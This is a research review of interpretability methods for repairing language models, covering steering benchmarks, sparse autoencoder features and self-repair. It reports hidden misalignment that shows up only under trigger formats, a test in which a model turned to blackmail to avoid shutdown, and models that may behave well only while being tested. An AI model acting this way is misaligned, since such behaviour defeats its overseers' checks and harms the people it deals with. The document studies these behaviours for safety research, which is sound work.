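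### Misalignment that the usual tests miss

Standard tests miss a good deal of misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When the researchers told the model to answer the same questions as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, 25 per cent of answers were misaligned. When only a fifth of the training data was insecure code, the figure was 22 per cent. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were 43 and 31 per cent.

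Retraining afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.4 per cent of the questions in Python format, which is very low, though about ten times the rate without that format. Retraining, the simple fix from OpenAI's first study, therefore seems to remove most of the misalignment, but it may take far more than 120 examples.

Inoculation prompting left the clearest triggers for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him. When asked its name in the format of the training questions, the model said "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. Most versions trained with inoculation did so in at most 1 per cent of replies, but the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent when the inoculation prompt was used again. Prompts that only resembled it, or told the model to do the opposite, also triggered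 the answer in some versions. In another experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's roughly halved the misalignment that the inoculation prompt triggered. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation the leading defence, so the weakness affects a method that developers use.

The model's activity helps predict which prompts will bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of it when they produce activity closer to that produced by the inoculation prompt. This measure compares whole activity vectors, so it doesn't need features either.

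Dubiński and colleagues didn't test preventative steering, concept ablation or BLOCK-EM with such cues. These methods might leave fewer triggers because they act on the persona rather than on the situations in which it appears, but misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM, which is a reason to doubt this.

One of their results does strengthen the case for monitoring features. Models trained on data with only 5 per cent insecure code still gave misaligned answers in Python format. At the same percentage, OpenAI had seen the toxic persona feature become more active while its misalignment test showed nothing, so the feature may have detected a real fault that the test missed. But the two studies diluted the bad code with different material, and neither measured both the feature and the hidden behaviour, so the match could be a coincidence. A direct test would need to measure both, along with a dense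 direction such as the evil persona vector, which might give the same warning without an autoencoder.

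## Steering five hundred concepts against simple methods

Each repair so far addressed a different fault and was judged by a different test against different rival methods, so it is hard to tell whether features are generally weaker than simpler methods or just did badly in particular cases. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on 500 concepts. The main task is steering, which means making a model bring a given concept into its answers to unrelated requests. Autoencoder features did badly, and several groups have since tried to explain or overturn that result.

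### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia displays an automatically written label for each feature, and AxBench used 500 of these labels for each layer it tested. A language model then wrote example texts for each concept, which the methods that need training data could use. AxBench tested the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 that Google had trained to follow instructions.

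For each concept, the steered model answers ten ordinary requests. Five serve to choose the steering strength and five to measure the result. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it addresses the request (i) and how fluent it is (f). The answer's score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three is zero.

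Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, print some answers scored this way. They steered Gemma with a feature for alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. It translated the phrase correctly, then warned against drinking too much. The judge gave 2 points for the concept, 2 for the request and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. When they steered with a feature for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model described Beijing. This answer got 2 points for the concept and 1 for fluency but none for the request, so it scored zero. An ordinary average would have given it 1, but under the harmonic mean a method can't make up for ignoring the user by mentioning the concept more often.

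### Prompts first, features near the bottom

The table gives AxBench's steering scores for Gemma 2 9B, where the highest possible score is 2.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

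A language model wrote the prompting instruction for each concept. Prompting doesn't act on any layer, but its two scores differ slightly because each layer had its own list of concepts. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 train a small change to the model's activity. ReFT-r1 restricts that change to a single dense direction, which it finds by training instead of by subtracting averages. AxBench tested ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights only on the smaller model. It ranked prompting first overall and fine-tuning second.

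Steering with features scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. Features did clearly worse than a difference of averages at layer 20 but only very slightly worse at layer 31, so among the dense directions, mainly the trained ones did well.

AxBench also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. Methods that use the model's activity did well at this, and a difference of averages did best. Features chosen by their labels detected concepts poorly, but choosing them with labelled examples made them much better. Choosing them this way made no difference to steering, as the last two rows of the table show, so a feature can detect a concept well and still be nearly useless for producing it.

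The prompting result seems solid. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) tested new prompts, averaging 93 tokens, on the same model and reported a score of 1.079. The LoRA result may be too low. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on the smaller Gemma 2 2B after a learning-rate search. That study used different requests and shorter answers, so its scores aren't directly comparable with AxBench's. Still, several replies to AxBench use the old LoRA score as their target.

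Prompting is the right comparison for someone choosing a repair, even though Jørgensen and Hansen suggest it can seem unfair because developers trained these models to follow instructions. The models that need repairing have usually had that training too.

Another objection, from *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), is that the concepts come from autoencoder features and are often very narrow, and that the requests weren't designed to test them. Taking the concepts from features should favour feature steering, because every concept is supposed to have a matching feature. But if the automatic label is wrong, feature steering uses a feature that doesn't represent the labelled concept, while the prompt and the trained methods work from the label as written. Much of the argument since has been about this labelling problem.

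### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which make the model produce it. One input feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "primary". When they turned it up strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". An output feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair", and at a suitable strength it made the model describe a girl with messy hair. Anthropic had seen a similar mismatch between features' labels and their effects when it steered bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

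To find output features, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 words that a feature's direction promotes most, using the same kind of dot product that shows which words a neuron makes more likely. They then turn the feature up on the neutral opening "In my experience," and look at the listed word that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that word has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V words, the output score is the rise in

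(1 − r/V) × p.

The "hair" feature scores 0.81 and the "primary" feature scores 0.000005. In a random sample, most early-layer features had high input scores, most late-layer features had high output scores, and few features had both.

The researchers' own test counts how many of a feature's 20 words appear in the generated text. Discarding features with low output scores raised the average count from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4 under the strictest filter. Keeping random sets of features of the same size brought no improvement. The test is rather close to the output score, since both depend on the same list of words.

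AxBench is a more independent test. There, features with an output score of at least 0.1 reached 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Without the filter, the features reached 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with AxBench's own results.

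The rest of the improvement comes from changes in the test. Arad and colleagues suggest that their different requests or an unstable judge may be responsible, and they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. They also calculated the scores differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer and then averages those scores, while they averaged each rating over a concept's answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 points for the concept and none for the request, a second gets the reverse, and both get 2 for fluency. Each answer scores zero in AxBench. The average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, so comparing these results with AxBench's published figures makes the features look better.

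The filtered average includes only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the scores for LoRA and the other methods cover all of them. Someone repairing a model can't ignore a fault just because its feature has a low output score. Knowing in advance that a feature won't steer well is still useful, because the developer can try something else.

The output-score filter did less well in a later test. *From Input to Output* (2026) applied it to 500 concepts in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, where unfiltered features scored 0.140. The paper also introduces a filter that uses descriptions of both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. Averaged over different numbers of concepts kept, this new filter did 23.2 per cent better than no filter and 30.5 per cent better than the output score. By these figures, the output score did about 6 per cent worse than no filter.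 The smaller model may explain part of the disagreement with Arad and colleagues, whose AxBench results come from the larger one.

### Features chosen and labelled with supervision

Jørgensen and Hansen blame the labels more than the features. They replaced Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma 2 9B's features with new ones based on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics.

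1. For each post, they calculate the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If the share is above a threshold, they treat the feature as predicting a tag, such as "baseball".
2. They score how well the predictions match the real tags, and use the best threshold for each pair of feature and tag.
3. They drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then keep the 50 best pairs from each forum.

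The score in the second step is a version of F1, a common measure of agreement:

2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN).

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature picks out, FP is the number of untagged posts it picks out, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. In ordinary F1, w is 1. With the researchers' setting, w is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1 per cent of posts.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". Feature A is active on 90 posts, 80 of which have the tag. Feature B is active on only 50, all of which have the tag. Ordinary F1 is higher for A, at 0.84 against 0.67. With w = 10, A's score drops to 0.57 and B's stays at 0.67. The method therefore tends to select features that are seldom active without the topic, even if they miss many posts about it.

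With the new labels, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. To check that their test wasn't more lenient than AxBench's, the researchers also steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, and the results were about as poor as AxBench had reported. The improvement also held at a layer they hadn't used to develop the method. But they couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the autoencoders available for it.

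The paper's full title says that autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines". Its abstract says only that they come close to LoRA, and Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge in the text that prompting is still better. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. They took the LoRA score from AxBench, where the concepts were narrow feature labels, and compared it with results from features for popular topics such as baseball or dinosaurs. Prompting was the only rival method they reran on the new topics. Its score rose as well, perhaps because the model understands simple topics better, so LoRA's might have risen too.

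On the concept rating alone, features scored nearly as well as prompts. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from the side effects of steering, which makes the text less fluent and the model worse at answering the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is less useful in production than in research, where it can confirm what a feature represents.

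For a developer with one known fault, supervision largely removes the autoencoder's main advantage, which is that it needs no labelled examples. Anyone with enough tagged posts to choose a baseball feature could use the same posts to calculate a difference of averages or train a probe, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test either on their data. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores isn't the best choice, and that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe steer about equally well. If choosing the features requires a probe, steering with the probe's own direction is an obvious alternative.

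The supervision is limited, however, because the tags only choose among directions that the autoencoder had already found without labels. When the researchers left out the output score and chose features by the tags alone, steering became only slightly worse. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding that what activates a feature is a poor guide to its effect. One possible explanation is that they looked at the single words that activate a feature most, whereas a feature that stays active through whole posts about baseball is more likely to represent the topic than to detect a word.

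### Looking at what a feature connects to

Anthropic has tried another way to predict a feature's effect without labelled examples. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, start with two features that seem to mean "green". Both are active when a model reads "What is the color of grass?", respond to similar text about the colour in code, and promote words for green. Turning down feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while turning down feature A changed nothing.

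The difference shows up in the later features each one affects. Feature A mostly connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes programmers use for colours. Feature B connects to features for naming colours in many languages, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggests that A should matter when someone asks for the hexadecimal value of green, and turning A down did change the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

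To rank these connections, the researchers take the direct effect of one feature on another and weight it by how often the two are active together. They then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. The score is

(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1),

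so a perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| What Claude saw about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Describing a feature by the texts that activate it, as is usual, was barely better than guessing. Adding the words it promotes and its connections improved the score from 0.457 to 0.355 (lower is better). The right feature's average rank among four candidates improved from about 2.4 to about 2.1. With only ten groups, one or two lucky cases could account for much of the gain, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

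With so few candidates, it would be simpler to steer with each one and see what happens, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. Using connections would save work with thousands of candidates. Goel and colleagues also used connections to examine several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and only that one made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers turned it up.

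### Counting more side effects

AxBench checks only whether an answer is fluent and addresses the request, so a method could score well while making the model worse at mathematics. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added measures of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They ran 23 methods on AxBench's concepts with the same two Gemma models, testing each adjustable method at several strengths.

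On both models, no method that acts on the model's activity had a stronger effect than a written prompt without also having larger side effects overall. One trained method raised the concept rating by 1.30 points on Gemma 2 9B, but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Stronger steering generally did more damage. Methods trained for steering tended to offer a better trade-off between effect and side effects than ready-made directions, such as autoencoder features and differences of averages. When the researchers switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish requests, the concept often still appeared, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

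Steering is difficult partly because the right strength is hard to find. In *Eiffel Tower Llama*, dlouapre steered Llama 3.1 8B towards the Eiffel Tower and found that only a narrow range of strengths worked. Holding the Eiffel Tower feature at a fixed value worked better than adding to it, contrary to what AxBench had found for Gemma. Using several Eiffel Tower features at once hardly helped, and prompting still gave the best results.

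### Adding a concept and correcting a fault

AxBench tests how well methods add a concept, but most repairs have to remove or weaken something. The two tasks can need different features. A developer can add a concept with one direction that makes the model produce it, but may have to block every such direction to remove it. Under BLOCK-EM, misalignment returned through features that weren't on the original list. A feature that is useless for adding a concept may also be the right one to ablate. SHIFT repaired a classifier largely by deleting features that detected gendered words. Arad and colleagues would call these input features.

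Prompting's lead may also be larger for adding a concept than for removing one. A model trained to follow instructions can easily mention baseball when told to. AxBench doesn't test faults like the bias in realistic hiring decisions, which persisted despite clear instructions.

A method also earns a higher steering score on AxBench for bringing the concept into answers where it doesn't belong. A repair should act only where the fault occurs, so AxBench's detection results may be more relevant to repairs than its steering scores. The steering scores do measure whether turning up a feature has the effect its label describes, which matters directly for repairs that strengthen something good, such as OpenAI's restoration of the helpful assistant feature.

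### Keeping regular expressions out of generated code

Tilde Research's *Sieve* (2024) tested how well features could remove an unwanted behaviour that a real company, Benchify, had encountered. Benchify used language models to write fuzz tests, which look for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs. It didn't want the tests to use regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but the models kept using them. According to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the company had already tried better prompts and asked a second model to rewrite the answers. The prompt was long, and whenever someone changed it to stop the regular expressions, the model began breaking other rules.

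Tilde Research and Adam Karvonen, who later worked on the hiring study, found features that respond to regular expressions and used them to steer a small Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B away from using regular expressions. In one version they always steered the model, and in another only when the features were active. They compared this with steering by a difference of averages and by probes trained on examples they had made themselves, generating 200 answers per method. Features gave the best trade-off between avoiding regular expressions and preserving the rest of the model's performance.

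For Llama, Tilde Research trained autoencoders on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. This took only about nine hours on one high-end graphics processor, but the autoencoders aren't meant for general use. The Llama result therefore depended on knowing in advance what kind of text to train on, though nobody had to label the regular expressions in it.

If the result holds, Marks considers it the first time autoencoders solved a problem that researchers hadn't set up themselves. Marks was surprised that features did better than prompts and wanted someone to check independently that no simple change to the prompt would work. Marks also had doubts about the probes, and put the chance that the team had merely been unlucky with its training examples at about 30 per cent. Marks expected the problem to disappear in larger models, which follow long instructions better. Nobody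 seems to have retested any of these points, and the models in the experiment are now far behind current ones.

The comparison also left out a very simple method. Because a program can easily spot a regular expression, the company could discard any answer that contains one and have the model try again. If a model breaks one rule 10 per cent of the time, this takes an average of 1.11 attempts per usable answer. With 20 such rules, it takes 8.2, and steering becomes more attractive. The developers said they hadn't considered this method and expected it to do well, although the model would often have to rewrite a whole block of code, because it commits to a regular expression several lines before writing one. Benchify never put the steering into production because it was busy with other parts of its product. The developers now think steering is most likely to be practical for faults that a text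 search can't detect.

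## Why locating a cause does not always give the best repair

Researchers have often found units that clearly influence a fault, but a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning repaired it better than changing those units did. Sometimes the reason is simple. Yang and colleagues found that toxicity depends on so many neurons that quieting a few hundred barely reduces it, and a feature that detects a concept may not make the model express it. But repairs can also disappoint when the chosen units have a strong effect of their own. Other parts of the network may compensate for the change, the evidence for the location may be weaker than it looks, or the features may reflect the autoencoder's training as much as the model.

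### Other parts of the network compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways. They first calculated how much the layer's own output raised the logit (the score before the model turns scores into probabilities) of the model's top answer to a factual prompt. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's own contribution, although it should fall by at least as much because the replacement can also disrupt later layers.

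The difference came from changes in later layers. A later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before, while later MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. Together, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the loss in the middle layers. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the cause.

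*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same effect on ordinary text after replacing the output of single attention heads. The effect was partial and very uneven. For the same head, later parts of the model restored almost nothing on some tokens, but on others they restored so much that the model predicted the next token better than before the replacement.

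Some of the compensation involves no other unit at all. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's contribution usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Let S be the divisor before the removal, S′ the divisor after it, and Δ the change in the head's own contribution. If nothing else changes, the logit changes by

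(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ.

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing that contribution then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, rather than −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30 per cent of a head's contribution on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

A few neurons in the last MLP block also did much of the compensating, but these neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. A developer who wanted to stop the compensation by switching off those neurons too would have to switch off many of them.

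Searches that ablate one unit at a time can also miss backup units, which take over when others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup attention heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.60, not much better than chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were ablated raised the AUROC to 0.94.

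### Backup or constant opposition?

It is tempting to think that these units react to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that they oppose the ablated unit all the time, and that ablation merely takes away what they were opposing. In each of four models, the researchers found one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the model's ability to judge statements true or false. They then varied the strength λ of those neurons' signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (reversed). If the opposition is constant, a later unit's contribution to the right verdict should follow a straight line,

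E = b + γλ,

with b and γ fixed. Suppose b is 0.5 and γ is −2. The unit contributes −1.5 in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal has gone. Someone who saw only those two results would think a backup had switched on, although the unit followed the same rule throughout.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, which means opposition. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well, whereas a true backup would stay flat and then rise. The evidence comes mainly from one task, and from units chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. If the pattern holds more widely, developers might be able to predict compensation, but ablating a unit would still remove less of the fault than they would expect from the unit's own contribution.

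In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They suggest that this is why steering often needs such extreme strengths, but they didn't test this. One test would be to steer along directions that the next layer doesn't reverse and see whether weaker steering is enough.

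Compensation may matter less in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave six Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They ablated enough attention heads to remove 0.5 logits from the right name's lead over the wrong one. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 logits of the loss remained. Backup heads still compensated partly in that model, since a similar ablation reduced the lead by about 0.30 logits more when the researchers stopped those heads from adjusting. This is one simple task, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards. But if the trend continues, compensation will explain fewer failed repairs in the models people use.

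It also can't explain why some edits succeed at places that seem to have little to do with the fault.

### A successful edit is weak evidence for a location

Researchers often test whether they have located the cause of a behaviour by editing that part of the model and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show that this was the best place to edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch found a case in which a successful edit gave almost no evidence about the cause's location.

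Wang and Veitch first used an existing method to make Alpaca 7B more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, and picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then steers each of these heads using the difference between its average activity on true and false answers. As the usual control, Wang and Veitch tried the same edit on 16 random sets of 16 heads. The heads picked by the probes did far better, so by this test the location mattered.

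But the random heads had received a worse edit. If a head's activity hardly differs between true and false answers, the difference of averages is mostly noise. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers and an objective similar to DPO's. The trained edit adds

(a · o)(W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + …)

to a layer's output. Here o is the combined activity of the layer's heads, and Wₕ is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream. Training chooses the vector a, which sets the strength of the edit on each token, and the vectors bₕ, which set its direction. Fixing bₕ at zero leaves head h unedited, so the researchers could confine the edit to any heads they liked.

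With trained edits, the 16 located heads did about as well as the same training applied to every head. The random sets often did just as well, so this result is not strong evidence that truthfulness depends on those 16. The researchers then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched training on every head, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

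The edits were somewhat less local than they sound, because the vector a can take input from every head in the layer. An edit that writes through a random head may therefore use information from a located one. Edits to the located heads also still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. And each head has 128 coordinates, which gives a trained edit much more freedom than it would have in a single neuron.

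Even with these limits, the experiment reveals a weakness in the random-unit control. If a repair involves training, researchers have to train the random units just as carefully, as Lee and colleagues did in their unlearning experiments. Ablation avoids this problem because setting a unit to zero requires no training, but other units may compensate for the loss.

Edits in many places can remove a fault, so a developer who only wants it gone can choose the place with the fewest side effects, which may not be where the fault arises.

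### Features depend on how the autoencoder was trained

A further problem with repairs that use autoencoder features is that the set of features can change from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30 per cent of them. So a team looking for the cause of a fault could find a feature that a second team, using the same model and data, would not.

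The unstable features may not be the important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, and most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing stable features affected the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

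Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run, but each run divided that region differently. An unstable feature can therefore reflect something real in the model without being a natural unit to edit. It would be sensible to check whether a feature reappears in a second autoencoder before basing a repair on it, though this doubles the compute needed for training.

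A feature could also reappear every time and still not correspond to anything the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The autoencoders found mostly the common features, so a rare fault is especially likely to have no feature of its own.

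In real models nobody knows the true features, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they kept some of the weights at or close to random values. If the usual tests detect meaningful features, the partly random versions should do badly.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
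| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the closest to repair, and in that row the partly random autoencoders did as well as the trained ones. As with Wang and Veitch's heads, a successful edit was not evidence that anyone had found the mechanism the model itself uses.

"Partly random" features can still have a lot of room for learning. In one version, training could move each feature's direction until its cosine similarity with the random starting direction fell to 0.8. At that limit, the direction is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction learned in training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't certify an autoencoder's features, which is a narrower claim than that the features are meaningless.

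### DeepMind's negative result

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether autoencoders were useful enough to justify the effort going into them. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks. They expected a classifier based on a few autoencoder features to generalize to new jailbreaks better than an ordinary probe, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental cues in the training data.

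An ordinary probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 0.999 on new data with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The best single autoencoder features did worse, even after the team trained the autoencoders further on chat conversations to make the comparison fair. Classifiers that combined several features were nearly perfect on familiar data, but their performance dropped more than the probe's on new data.

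Features did help the team find a fault in the data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The team removed such cues before running the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well. They think they could have found the cues without an autoencoder, given more time.

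The team decided to put less work into improving autoencoders, at least for a while. They cited their own test and the weak results autoencoders had in Kantamneni and colleagues' work on probing, Farrell and colleagues' work on unlearning, and AxBench's tests of steering. They reasoned that any single failure might come from a badly chosen task, but if autoencoders were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. The team still recommends autoencoders for investigating puzzling behaviour.

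In the comments, Marks objected that the task couldn't show what the team wanted to know, because it tested whether relying on a few concepts helps a classifier generalise. Even a perfect autoencoder might therefore not produce classifiers that generalise better. Marks would accept a test in which a person reads the features and removes the irrelevant ones, as in SHIFT. Marks also thought researchers had often been poor at choosing applications where interpretability had a realistic chance of helping.

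A member of the team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against autoencoders if a probe can detect it and their features can't, whatever the reason. That is a good reason to choose the probe for this task, but a weaker reason to doubt that autoencoders find real concepts. The post also expresses doubt about whether even an ideal autoencoder should have beaten the probe.

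Despite their dispute, Marks and the team both see autoencoders as a way to group a model's activity into useful clusters rather than as a route to its true concepts. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like those SHIFT was meant for, where no available data separate the right basis for an answer from the wrong one. Another commenter doubted such cases would arise in practice if developers put the effort they would have spent on interpretability into creating the data instead. That may be true of hiring, but it would be much harder to create examples that separate what a model believes from what it thinks its user believes.

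### How to judge interpretability

Interpretability research that aims to produce tools needs tests that those tools can fail. Orgad and colleagues cite Casper's 2023 argument that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools, and they think newer benchmarks such as AxBench have begun to help. They blame incentives for much of the problem. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, while colleagues may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged more than a fifth of the submitted papers as not actionable enough.

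The same paper defends research with no immediate use. It cites early work that described MLP blocks as key-value stores, which proposed no repair but led to ROME and its successors. This example is weaker now that ordinary fine-tuning has caught up with those editors. A stronger example is representation fine-tuning, a family of methods inspired by findings from interpretability. It includes LoReFT, which came closest to prompting's performance on AxBench's larger model. In this case, understanding led to a better way of training that doesn't require locating each concept first.

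Understanding a model's internals could also help diagnose problems, as it may have done with Claude's language switching. One participant in the DeepMind discussion thought that researchers can already answer many questions about the causes of a model's behavior without looking inside it, but that this might change.

A survey by Barez and colleagues lists false confidence among the risks of interpretability. A developer who suppresses a feature linked to deception might conclude that the model has become honest, while other units go on producing the same behaviour. Someone may still have to look inside, because behavioural tests can miss a model that behaves well only because it is being tested.
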